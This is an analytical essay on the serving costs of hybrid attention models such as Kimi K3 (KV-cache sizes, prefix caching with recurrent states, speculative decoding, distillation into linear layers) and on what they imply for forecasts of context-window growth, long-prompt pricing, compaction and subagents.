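A KDA layer has 96 heads, each with a 128 × 128 matrix, and these matrices take up 3 MiB per layer. Storing the last three inputs of the layer's short convolutions adds 216 KiB. The 69 KDA layers together use about 222 MiB, however long the text is.

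If all 93 layers used MLA, each token would add 104.6 KiB and there would be no fixed part.

| Tokens | Kimi K3 | All 93 layers with MLA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 249 MiB | 105 MiB | 0.4 |
| 4,096 | 330 MiB | 419 MiB | 1.3 |
| 32,768 | 1.06 GiB | 3.27 GiB | 3.1 |
| 131,072 | 3.59 GiB | 13.1 GiB | 3.6 |
| 1,048,576 | 27.2 GiB | 104.6 GiB | 3.8 |

*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* puts the break-even point at 2,923 tokens. The savings ratio cannot exceed 93/24, or about 3.9, because the MLA layers' cache keeps growing with context length.

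These figures assume 16-bit numbers throughout. The serving software vLLM keeps the KDA matrices at 32 bits, which raises the fixed part to 429 MiB and the break-even point to about 5,650 tokens. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), an LMSYS post about a rival to vLLM, reports about 54 MB of KDA state on each of eight GPUs and 27 KB of MLA cache per token, which fits the 32-bit calculation. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives a lower cache figure of 22.9 GiB per million tokens because it counts only the 512-number latent.

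Most of K3's total saving comes from MLA. Ordinary attention with 96 heads would store 48 KiB per token in each layer, or about 4.4 TiB across all layers at a million tokens. MLA alone shrinks that by a factor of about 43, and KDA shrinks what remains by a further factor of 3.8.

How a server divides the model among its GPUs can matter as much as KDA does. The usual method splits each layer by head. This divides the KDA states among the GPUs, but all the heads in an MLA layer share one latent vector, so every GPU keeps a full copy of the MLA cache. When LMSYS replayed real coding-agent sessions on eight GPUs, throughput collapsed at 16 simultaneous sessions. Storing each token's entry on only one GPU raised the cache's capacity from 1.5 million to 12.2 million tokens, and the server then handled 48 sessions at 541 tokens per second. After that, the KDA states limited the number of sessions,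 because the server can't split them by token.

### Why the speedup depends on length

A hybrid removes part of the attention work and leaves everything else in place. The 8-billion-parameter Llama shows what this means for speed. Suppose three quarters of its layers were recurrent and their own work took no time. Counting operations for prefill, and bytes read from memory for decode, gives these upper limits:

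| Tokens | Speedup in prefill | Speedup in decode, one user |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| 32,768 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 131,072 | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| 1,048,576 | 3.4 times | 3.0 times |

At 8,192 tokens, the model spends nearly all its time on the feed-forward networks and on reading weights, so even instantaneous attention would hardly speed it up. On a busy server, faster attention starts to speed up decoding at shorter context lengths, because users share each read of the weights and attention therefore takes a larger share of the time.

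The speedup from Kimi Linear, Moonshot AI's 48-billion-parameter hybrid model, grows with context length. Zhang and colleagues report that it runs at about the same speed as full attention at 4,000 tokens, with a 3.98-fold speedup at 128,000 and a 6.3-fold speedup in decoding at a million. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) reports that each new token took 1.84 milliseconds at a million tokens, compared with 11.48 milliseconds for the version with multi-head latent attention (MLA) in every layer.

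The smaller cache alone can't explain the sixfold gain. Batch size is probably part of the reason. A server with room for 1.8 full-attention caches can serve only one user at a time, but the same memory holds seven caches a quarter of the size, so each read of the weights produces seven tokens instead of one. The sixfold figure therefore applies to a server with several users, and a single user would see a smaller gain. Moonshot AI also quoted a 6.3-fold gain when it launched K3, which suggests that the number comes from the smaller model.

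Ring-linear, a family of hybrids from the Chinese company Ant Group, shows a similar crossover in prefill. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that Ring-linear overtook Ring-2.0, its softmax counterpart, only on prompts longer than 8,000 tokens. By 64,000 tokens, Ring-linear's throughput was more than twice that of Ring-2.0.

For short texts and a single user, ordinary engineering has mattered more than the choice of layer. LMSYS raised K3's decode speed from 44.3 to 112.5 tokens per second by merging small GPU programs and speeding up communication between GPUs. Merging the steps inside the KDA layers accounted for only about 1.5 tokens per second of the gain.

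### Reusing a prompt when the past is one merged state

When MiniMax explained in 2025 why it had returned to full attention, it named three unsolved problems in serving linear attention: prefix caching, the numerical precision of the state, and speculative decoding. Developers have since found workable solutions to all three, but each solution reduces the savings.

Prefix caching keeps the cache from an earlier request and reuses it when a new request starts with the same text. Agents depend on it because every step sends the whole history again with a little added. In an example from K3's technical report, a coding request contains 400,000 tokens from earlier turns and 4,000 new ones. If the server still has the cache, it processes only the 4,000 new tokens. At Moonshot AI's launch prices of $0.30 per million cached tokens and $3.00 per million uncached ones, the input costs about 13 cents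 with the cache and $1.21 without it.

A KV cache is easy to reuse because its entries never change. If two requests share their first 10,000 tokens, the server keeps the entries for those tokens and drops the rest. A recurrent state merges everything up to the last token, and the server can't run it backwards, so the server needs a copy saved at exactly the point where the two texts diverge.

Saving a copy of the recurrent state at every possible point would take too much memory. A single 32-bit copy of K3's KDA state takes as much memory as the MLA cache for about 16,000 tokens. With a copy every 512 tokens, a million-token text would need about 857 GiB, eight times as much as an all-MLA model would. Before K3's release, serving software avoided this by storing recurrent states in large blocks, but a request could reuse only whole blocks. Two requests could share almost their entire prompt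 and still fail to reuse it because the shared part didn't fill a block (vLLM, 2026).

Moonshot AI and vLLM's developers let a cache match end inside a block. K3's cache compares texts in 512-token units, while a physical block holds 6,144 tokens. The server finds the longest matching prefix, goes back to the latest point within it that has a saved KDA state, and resumes prefill from there. It copies the saved state before using it so the new request doesn't overwrite the original.

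vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes three rules for choosing which states to save. The software always saves the state at the end of a prompt, since the next turn of a conversation usually starts there. It can also save states at fixed intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens. When a second request shares a prefix that has no saved state, the software saves one there so that a third request can reuse it. SGLang similarly recomputes from the nearest saved state to the point where two requests diverge, and saves a new state there.

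As SemiAnalysis points out, these copies mean that a linear-attention layer doesn't use constant memory in real serving. With a 32-bit copy every 32,768 tokens, a million-token session would hold 32 copies, totaling 13.4 GiB. K3's total would rise from about 27 to 41 GiB, and its advantage over an all-MLA model would fall from 3.8 to about 2.6 times. A server that keeps only the states at the ends of prompts loses much less of that advantage, but it has to recompute more when a request branches off elsewhere.

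Other hybrids can now use the same system. LMSYS (2026) describes a single prefix cache for models, including K3 and DeepSeek-V4, that mix several kinds of memory.

### Precision, speculation and kernels

A KV cache tolerates low precision fairly well because the model rounds each entry only once. A recurrent layer rounds its state at every token and computes the next update from the rounded state, so small errors can accumulate. LMSYS found a related problem in an early version of its K3 software, which used a slightly different formula for the decay in one place. The state gradually drifted, although every output looked correct.

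Storing the state at 32 bits is safer, but it adds memory traffic. For every new token, K3 reads and rewrites all its KDA matrices, which at 32 bits comes to 828 MiB per user. It reads the MLA cache without rewriting it. The fixed-size states therefore cause more traffic than the growing cache up to about 31,000 tokens of context, provided each cache entry is stored on only one GPU.

*LeapQuant* (2026) stores the state at lower precision, which speeds up Kimi Linear's decoding by 1.18 times at 8,000 tokens with 512 users. The gain shrinks as the text gets longer because the full-attention layers take up more of each step. In two cut-down models that combine linear and sparse attention, the speedup was still 1.20 to 1.23 times at around 100,000 tokens.

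Speculative decoding uses a small draft model to propose several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects. With a KV cache, the server discards the rejected tokens' entries. A KDA layer has already merged them into its state, so the simplest fix is to save a copy of the state after each proposed token. For eight tokens, this takes 512 KiB per head, or about 3.2 GiB per user across K3's 6,624 KDA heads.

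LMSYS' ReplaySSM stores only the inputs to each state update, such as the key, value and decay. After tokens are accepted, the server applies their updates to the last confirmed state. The stored inputs take 16 KiB per head, or about 104 MiB per user, and the resulting state is exactly the same as with saved copies of the state. Decoding is no faster than with saved copies, but the server can handle several times as many users at once.

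Speculative decoding is well worth the effort. It raised vLLM's speed for a single K3 user from 118 to 370 tokens per second. A hybrid that couldn't use it would lose roughly as much speed as Kimi Linear gains over full attention at 128,000 tokens.

Linear attention also started with less mature kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU. *FlashKDA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Moonshot AI's kernels for KDA prefill. These kernels use the chunkwise method with chunks of 16 tokens, so a million tokens take 62,500 sequential steps. Aesop Academy (2026), a news site, reports that FlashKDA is 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as the previous open-source kernels on an NVIDIA H20.

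Some of the early inefficiency came from the software more than the mathematics. vLLM at first prepared K3's data with code written for a different linear-attention layer, which took 870 microseconds per step. A dedicated version takes 34 microseconds, and this change alone reduced latency by 6% for a single user's request with speculative decoding. Gains of this size suggest that speed comparisons from 2025 understate how fast hybrids can run now, though kernels for full and sparse attention have improved too.

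### Are these designs really sub-quadratic?

Critics often argue that the "sub-quadratic" designs that work well are still quadratic and improve on attention only by a constant factor, while the designs that avoid quadratic growth perform worse. On this view, Kimi Linear and DeepSeek's sparse attention are good engineering, but they are incremental improvements to the Transformer, like many others.

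K3's memory saving levels off below 3.9 times, and its cache would still need about 270 GiB at ten million tokens. MLA saves far more, though it isn't considered sub-quadratic. Purely recurrent models do avoid quadratic growth, but they remain much worse than attention at recall.

Even a constant-factor saving can decide whether a long context is practical. A fourfold saving in memory lets a server hold four times as many long sessions, or sessions four times as long. The rate of growth is also a poor guide to how much computation a model needs within a fixed window. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is formally quadratic, but its computation per generated token hardly rises as the context grows to a million tokens. The quadratic growth would matter much more at a hundred million tokens.

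The criticism could also become outdated if sparse attention with tree-structured search proves both accurate and fast. But its first half still holds for the large open models released up to December 2026.

### Converting a trained Transformer

Developers can get these savings without training a hybrid from scratch. They replace some or all of the attention layers in an existing Transformer and train the new layers to behave like the old ones. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher.

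The usual procedure has three steps. The developer first copies the old layer's query, key and value matrices into the new layer, where they have much the same roles. Each new layer then learns to reproduce the output of the attention layer it replaces, given the same input. Finally, the whole student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token, usually by minimizing

$$\sum_x p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(x)}{p_{\text{student}}(x)}$$

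where $x$ runs over the vocabulary. If the teacher gives "contract" 60% and "agreement" 35%, the student learns both numbers, while ordinary training would teach it only which word came next. The feed-forward networks, which hold most of the parameters, start with the teacher's weights, so the student doesn't have to learn its general knowledge again.

As a result, conversion takes relatively little training. Junxiong Wang, Daniele Paliotta and colleagues used about 20 billion tokens in *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024), compared with 1.4 trillion for each model in the Kimi Linear experiment. Their hybrid kept a quarter of the attention layers and came close to the original model on chat benchmarks. *RADLADS* (2025) replaced every attention layer in Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters, using only 350 to 700 million training tokens. Converting the largest model cost less than $2,000.

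Scores on short texts can hide what a model loses in conversion. *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?* (2025) converted SmolLM2, a Transformer with 1.7 billion parameters, into several purely linear models. The versions using KDA and plain linear attention both scored about 45% on an easy science test. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, KDA scored 40.0% and plain linear attention 26.1%. Plain linear attention scored zero on every long-context test, while KDA's scores ranged from zero to 97.4%. A converted model without any attention layers has the same fixed-size memory as one trained from scratch, and training it to imitate a teacher model can't enlarge that memory.

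Converting to sparse attention requires less relearning because the model keeps its softmax and original keys and values. That is why Lufkin and colleagues could leave the Qwen model's own weights unchanged. A developer who already has a good full-attention model can therefore add sparse attention with less risk to recall, but this saves less memory unless the new design also compresses the cache.

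## What do these designs imply for forecasts of long-context capability?

Cheaper attention lowers the cost of longer context windows, but most leading models still accept about a million tokens, as the longest-window models did in 2024. Developers have also enabled agents to work for days by having them summarize their history, keep notes and divide the work. A forecast therefore depends on whether cost is what limits context windows, and on how well these methods substitute for longer ones.

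### Context windows since 2023

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023. It collected the window lengths of 123 models, kept the models that ranked among the ten longest at their release, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length. Resampling the data gave a 90% range of 10-fold to 50-fold a year.

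Context windows are no longer growing at that rate. If a million-token window had grown 30-fold a year from June 2025, it would have reached about 160 million tokens by December 2026. At 10-fold a year, it would have reached 32 million.

| Released | Model | Window (tokens) | Input price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4, long version | 32,000 | $60 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | – |
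| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million | – |
| Early 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 million | $0.10 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 1 million | $2 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million | – |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | – |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 million | $3 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1.05 million | $10, or $20 if the prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 million | $10 |
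| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1 million | $3 |

Some models accept longer inputs. Grok 4.20 takes 2 million tokens, according to Inferse's directory page *Gemma 4 26B A4B (free)*, which also lists other models, and Subquadratic's Savant takes 4 million. LLM Reference's *Best Long Context LLMs (2026)* ranks LTM-2-mini, from the start-up Magic, first with 100 million. But Magic announced that model in 2024, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not matched its context length.

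In 2026 the developers with shorter context windows caught up. LLM Stats' *GPT-5.2* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 200,000 tokens in late 2025, the same as Claude 2.1 two years earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then brought their developers' main models up to a million tokens, which Llama 4 Maverick and earlier Gemini models had reached by April 2025. AI Central's *The million token models* argues that window size no longer distinguishes frontier models. It counts five that reached a million tokens in one quarter of early 2026, which is too high given the earlier Llama and Gemini models.

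The limit on answer length has grown more recently. Gemini 4 Argon can write up to 1,048,576 tokens at once (杨, 2026, *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*), although the prompt, reasoning and answer must share a window of that size. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 can write up to 128,000. A chat app may also offer less context than its model supports. *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, 2026) describes complaints that Gemini chats lose track well before the million tokens Google advertises.

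### Prices of long prompts

Per-token prices have fallen much less than context windows have grown. Filling GPT-4's 32,000-token window cost about $2 in 2023. Filling GPT-6 Astra's window, which is 33 times as long, costs $21, so the price per token in a full window has fallen by two-thirds. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra and doubles the rate for the whole request when the prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. This comparison uses OpenAI's most capable model at each date. Smaller models were already far cheaper in early 2025, when Google charged 10 cents to fill the million-token window of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

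Surcharges for long prompts have started to disappear. Anthropic charged double for long prompts until it introduced a single rate for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to AI Productivity. Rosa Del Mar (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI still charged more at that time above 200,000 and 272,000 tokens, respectively. Google still raises the price of its third-generation Pro model from $2 to $4 above 200,000 tokens. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) finds no such threshold for that newer model.

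Agents depend more on the price of cached input, because they resend their history at every step. OpenAI charged $1.00 per million cached tokens for GPT-6 Astra and $0.40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a cut of 60%, while the ordinary input price fell by 20% (OpenAI's *Flagship models*). Claude Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million cached tokens (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*).

### Usable length has grown faster

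Epoch AI also estimated the longest input on which models scored an average of 80% across two tests, one of story comprehension and the other the version of MRCR with two look-alikes. Among the top models, this length rose more than 250-fold in nine months. The fitted trend was a 3,000-fold increase per year, with a 90% range of 200-fold to 20,000-fold.

The estimated length at which a model's accuracy drops to 80% is very sensitive to small changes in accuracy. If a model loses five points each time the text gets ten times longer, gaining five points at every length makes the estimate ten times larger. This may be why Epoch AI's figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from about 26,000 tokens for the May 2025 version to 877,000 for the June version. The June figure is also an extrapolation, since the story test stops at 192,000 tokens.

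Usable length has improved. In June 2025, the best model in Epoch AI's data scored above 80% on MRCR with eight look-alikes only on inputs of 8,000 tokens. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored above 96% on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. Usable length therefore grew at least 64-fold in 15 months, or about 28-fold a year, though the two results may come from different versions of the test and developers can train models for it. On this task, usable length now matches the context window, so it can't grow much further until windows get longer.

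### The case that longer contexts matter

Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* argues that cheap long inputs could matter even to people who never need to read a longer document, mainly because they could let models learn on the job. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so a correction no longer affects its work once it leaves the context. If the context could hold months of work, the model could keep using old corrections without further training. Epoch AI credits versions of this idea to Aman Sanger, a co-founder of the coding company Cursor, and to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

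How much experience fits in a context window depends on how the system records it. Two screenshots a second, at 250 tokens each, would fill a million-token window in about half an hour, and 10 billion tokens would hold about eight months. Text takes much less room. Epoch AI assumes that an office worker reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, which adds about 60,000. If that total is rounded up to 100,000 tokens a day, a million-token window would hold ten days, and 35 million tokens would hold about a year.

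A record of this kind leaves out much of what people learn from experience, such as how a task should feel when it is going well. Epoch AI accepts this objection but thinks developers could partly overcome it. A model could use idle time to reorganize its notes and connect new information with old. It could also store experience in a learned KV cache, which can hold more detail than a written summary.

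Reducing the compute needed for long contexts would also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Long tasks need long attempts, which rarely succeed. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success, and 300 have a 95% chance. If each attempt took less compute, the developer could run more of them. A model also needs a long context to check a long piece of work or to help build the simulated workplaces in which other models train.

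There is direct evidence that cost has limited context windows. Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that accepted 10 million tokens but chose not to release it because it was too expensive to run.

### The link to METR's trend

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in this length accelerated by 40% in October 2024, and connects the timing with reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Longer tasks produce longer histories, so larger context windows could also contribute to the trend, but the standard window of Anthropic's models was 200,000 tokens both before and after that date.

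Longer windows might still be necessary for tasks lasting weeks or months, as Epoch AI's essay argues. But an hour of human work doesn't correspond to a fixed number of tokens. An agent may use a few thousand tokens to fix a bug that takes a person an hour, or a million if it keeps trying approaches that fail. Forecasting window length from METR's trend therefore requires knowing how many tokens agents use per task and how many they need to keep.

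### What a one-off saving is worth

When attention accounts for most of the compute and memory use, a 3:1 hybrid roughly doubles the length a model can process with the same prefill compute and quadruples the length that fits in the same memory.

If windows grow by a factor of $G$ a year, a design that multiplies the affordable length by $g$ is worth

$$12\,\frac{\ln g}{\ln G}\ \text{months}$$

of that growth.

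| Growth in window length | Value of doubling the length | Value of quadrupling it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times a year (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2.4 months | 4.9 months |
| 10 times a year (low end of its range) | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 2.9 times a year (from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra) | 7.7 months | 15.5 months |

On Epoch AI's trend, a hybrid would make a given context window available only a few months earlier, which is hardly noticeable given how uncertain the trend is. The last row is the more realistic guide because it covers the whole period up to September 2026. In that row, the memory saving would make the window available more than a year earlier.

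Doubling is also an upper limit, because models always do some computation besides attention. If three quarters of the layers in the 8-billion-parameter Llama were recurrent and took no time, the computation it now uses for a million-token prompt would cover 1.9 times as many tokens, and the computation for a 131,072-token prompt would cover only 1.7 times as many.

Sparse attention can save more. By the formulas for MiniMax Sparse Attention, the operations that full attention needs for a million tokens would be enough for about 5.6 million. That increase equals six months of growth if context length grows 30-fold a year, or 19 months if it grows 2.9-fold a year. But a developer can make such a switch only once, and later growth has to come from cheaper hardware, larger budgets or another new design.

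### What slower growth would change

The advantage of sub-quadratic designs over quadratic ones compounds as compute grows. Each time the compute available for a prompt grows tenfold, the longest prompt that can be processed grows 3.2-fold if compute scales quadratically with length $n$, 4.6-fold if it scales as $n^{1.5}$, and tenfold if it scales linearly. After three such increases, the longest prompt has grown 32-fold, 100-fold and 1,000-fold, respectively.

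The same arithmetic helps explain why the early trend didn't last. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, going from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, a 16-fold increase, takes 44 times the computation. Going from one million to ten million takes 95 times the computation, though the text is only 10 times as long. Once attention accounts for most of the computation, a window that grows 30-fold a year takes 900 times as much computation to fill each year. Developers could extend short windows quickly because each extra token took little computation, but this had become much harder by a million tokens.

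Memory is a separate limit, since even sparse attention with a sub-quadratic indexer needs ten times the memory for ten times the text.

Computing requirements do not fully explain current context limits, though. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs so little memory per token that its long-range cache would take about 9 GB at ten million tokens, yet its context window is one million. Kimi K3 has the same limit despite its small cache. Something else must be contributing, such as a shortage of good training data, lower accuracy at greater lengths, or weak demand.

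### Long training data

Models learn to use long texts by training on examples whose distant parts depend on each other, and such examples become scarcer as length increases. By Epoch AI's count, the first Harry Potter novel is about 100,000 tokens long, so it would take about a hundred novels of that length to fill a ten-million-token window. Joining unrelated books doesn't create the needed dependence between distant parts, because a model can predict the hundredth book just as well without the other 99. Large codebases and legal files are better examples, but they are far rarer than ordinary web pages, and many are private.

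Long agent sessions may provide the missing training data. Each step depends on earlier ones, and the sessions have no natural length limit. Moonshot AI says that Kimi K3 designed a small chip in a single 48-hour run. Reinforcement learning on sessions like this would reward a model for remembering what it did on the first day, without requiring long human-written texts.

But this kind of training is slow. If each attempt takes two days, a researcher who changes the training method has to wait at least that long to learn whether it helped. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI, calls this wait "the strongest case for long timelines". Researchers can run many experiments at once, but they often need the results of one to plan the next. More efficient attention shortens the time a model spends processing and generating text, but not the hours spent waiting for programs to compile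 or tests to finish.

### Windows that models can't use

Llama 4 Scout shows most clearly why forecasts shouldn't be based on window size. It accepts 10 million tokens, but in Epoch AI's data it reaches 80% accuracy only on inputs of up to 464 tokens. Even on the less demanding tests AI Central cites, its recall gets worse beyond a million tokens.

Agents can also fail in ways that simple retrieval tests don't reveal. In Vending-Bench, a simulation where a model runs a vending machine business, models sometimes lose large sums long before their context windows are full. Epoch AI adds that models in long conversations can give too much weight to their earlier mistakes, and users often get better results by starting a new chat. In these cases a longer history lowers performance, even if keeping it takes little memory or compute.

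### Summaries, files and subagents

An agent can work without keeping its whole history in its context window. It can summarize old history when the context reaches a set length, as OpenAI's Codex does, which is called compaction. It can also keep notes to search later, or give parts of the task to other copies of the model, called subagents.

Compaction, in which an agent restarts from a short summary every $w$ tokens, avoids quadratic growth without any change to the layers. Keeping $n$ tokens of history in one window takes about $n^2/2$ comparisons, while compaction takes about $nw/2$, which grows in proportion to $n$. For a history of ten million tokens and a summary every 300,000, compaction takes 33 times fewer comparisons. Sub-quadratic layers therefore have to compete with a method that takes little compute and works with any model.

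Customers have a reason to use compaction too, because it lowers their bills. If an agent adds 4,000 tokens at each step until it reaches a million, it sends about 125 million tokens of history over 250 steps. At the $0.25 per million cached tokens given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, that costs about $31, compared with $9 if the agent summarizes every 300,000 tokens. For a ten-million-token session at the same rates, the costs would be about $3,100 and $93, because without summarizing, the total grows with the square of the session's length.

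Keeping its full history in context gave Kimi K3 no measurable gain in accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. It scored 90.4 when it kept everything in a million-token window and 91.2 when it compacted its history at 300,000 tokens. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points and the difference could easily be chance.

BrowseComp suits compaction, however, because its questions have short answers and most of the history is unsuccessful searches, which a summary can safely drop. The two settings were also identical for any question that K3 answered before reaching 300,000 tokens. A long software project is harder to summarize, because a detail that seems irrelevant at first can explain a bug days later.

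A summary is like a recurrent state because the model has to select what to keep before it is clear what it will need. Notes and saved files are closer to sparse attention because nothing is lost from storage, but the model has to find the right passage. Moving memory outside the model changes the resources needed to handle these problems but doesn't remove them.

Models can also depend on the exact form of their history. Moonshot AI warns that K3's output may become very unstable if the software running it doesn't return all of its earlier reasoning. K3 still did well on BrowseComp with compaction, so it seems to handle a planned summary of its history much better than missing reasoning.

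By dividing the work, an agent can use much more text than fits in its context window. In one example from Moonshot AI, K3 drew on more than 11,000 pages of company reports and other documents for a history of the chip industry. By Epoch AI's rules of thumb, that would be roughly 4 to 7 million tokens, too many for K3's window to hold at once. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents and work on engineering problems for days. If each subagent read a million tokens, a thousand of them could read a billion.

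Splitting a task among subagents works best when the parts are independent, as in K3's analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events with more than 20 subagents. It works less well when the answer depends on two details that different subagents read and left out of their reports as unimportant. Longer context windows would help most with such tasks.

### What would favor each view

The most informative experiment would repeat K3's BrowseComp comparison at greater lengths and on other tasks. The same model would work on a long software project or a large legal file, once with its full history and once with compaction, at one million, four million and ten million tokens. If the model did better with its full history, and its lead grew with length, that would be good evidence that architecture affects what agents can do. If the two versions still performed equally well at ten million tokens, cheaper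 attention would mainly save money.

Context window sizes and prices are less direct evidence. If leading developers sold ten-million-token windows without a surcharge, and their models answered questions across the whole length about as well as they now do at a million tokens, this would fit the view that cost had been the obstacle. A longer window without that accuracy, like Llama 4 Scout's, would be weak evidence. If windows stayed near a million tokens through 2027 while attention in open models needed less and less compute, cost would look less important than training or demand.

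The length of tasks that models can complete could also inform these forecasts. If METR's measurements of it keep rising at their present pace while context windows stay the same size, summaries and subagents are probably good enough for the tasks METR measures. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because slower progress in reinforcement learning or hardware could also cause it.

The evidence so far slightly favors the substitutes for longer context windows. Agents went from short tasks to projects of several days with windows no longer than those of the longest-context models in 2024. But developers have had little chance to test much longer windows, because no leading lab has sold one that works well.

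### What closed labs don't publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish their models' context window sizes and prices but not the design of their attention layers, so outsiders don't know which savings these companies have already used. If a lab still uses full attention in every layer, switching to sparse attention could let its models process several times as much text with the same computation. But if it switched a year ago, past trends already include that gain, and a forecast that adds it to the trend would count it twice.

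Prices are weak evidence of how much computation commercial models use on long prompts. With full attention, a million-token prompt takes about 18 times as much computation per token as a very short one in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and about 6 times as much in the 405-billion-parameter version. OpenAI charges at most twice as much per token for long prompts, and Anthropic's price list has one rate for all context lengths. We would expect such prices if both companies had greatly reduced the computation attention requires. But a company can also charge a little more for short prompts to cover the cost of long ones, or accept a lower margin to win customers.

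Switching from full attention to a design like MiniMax's would give OpenAI a gain equal to up to 19 months of growth in its context windows, at their growth rate since 2023. If OpenAI has already switched, there is no further gain to forecast from it.
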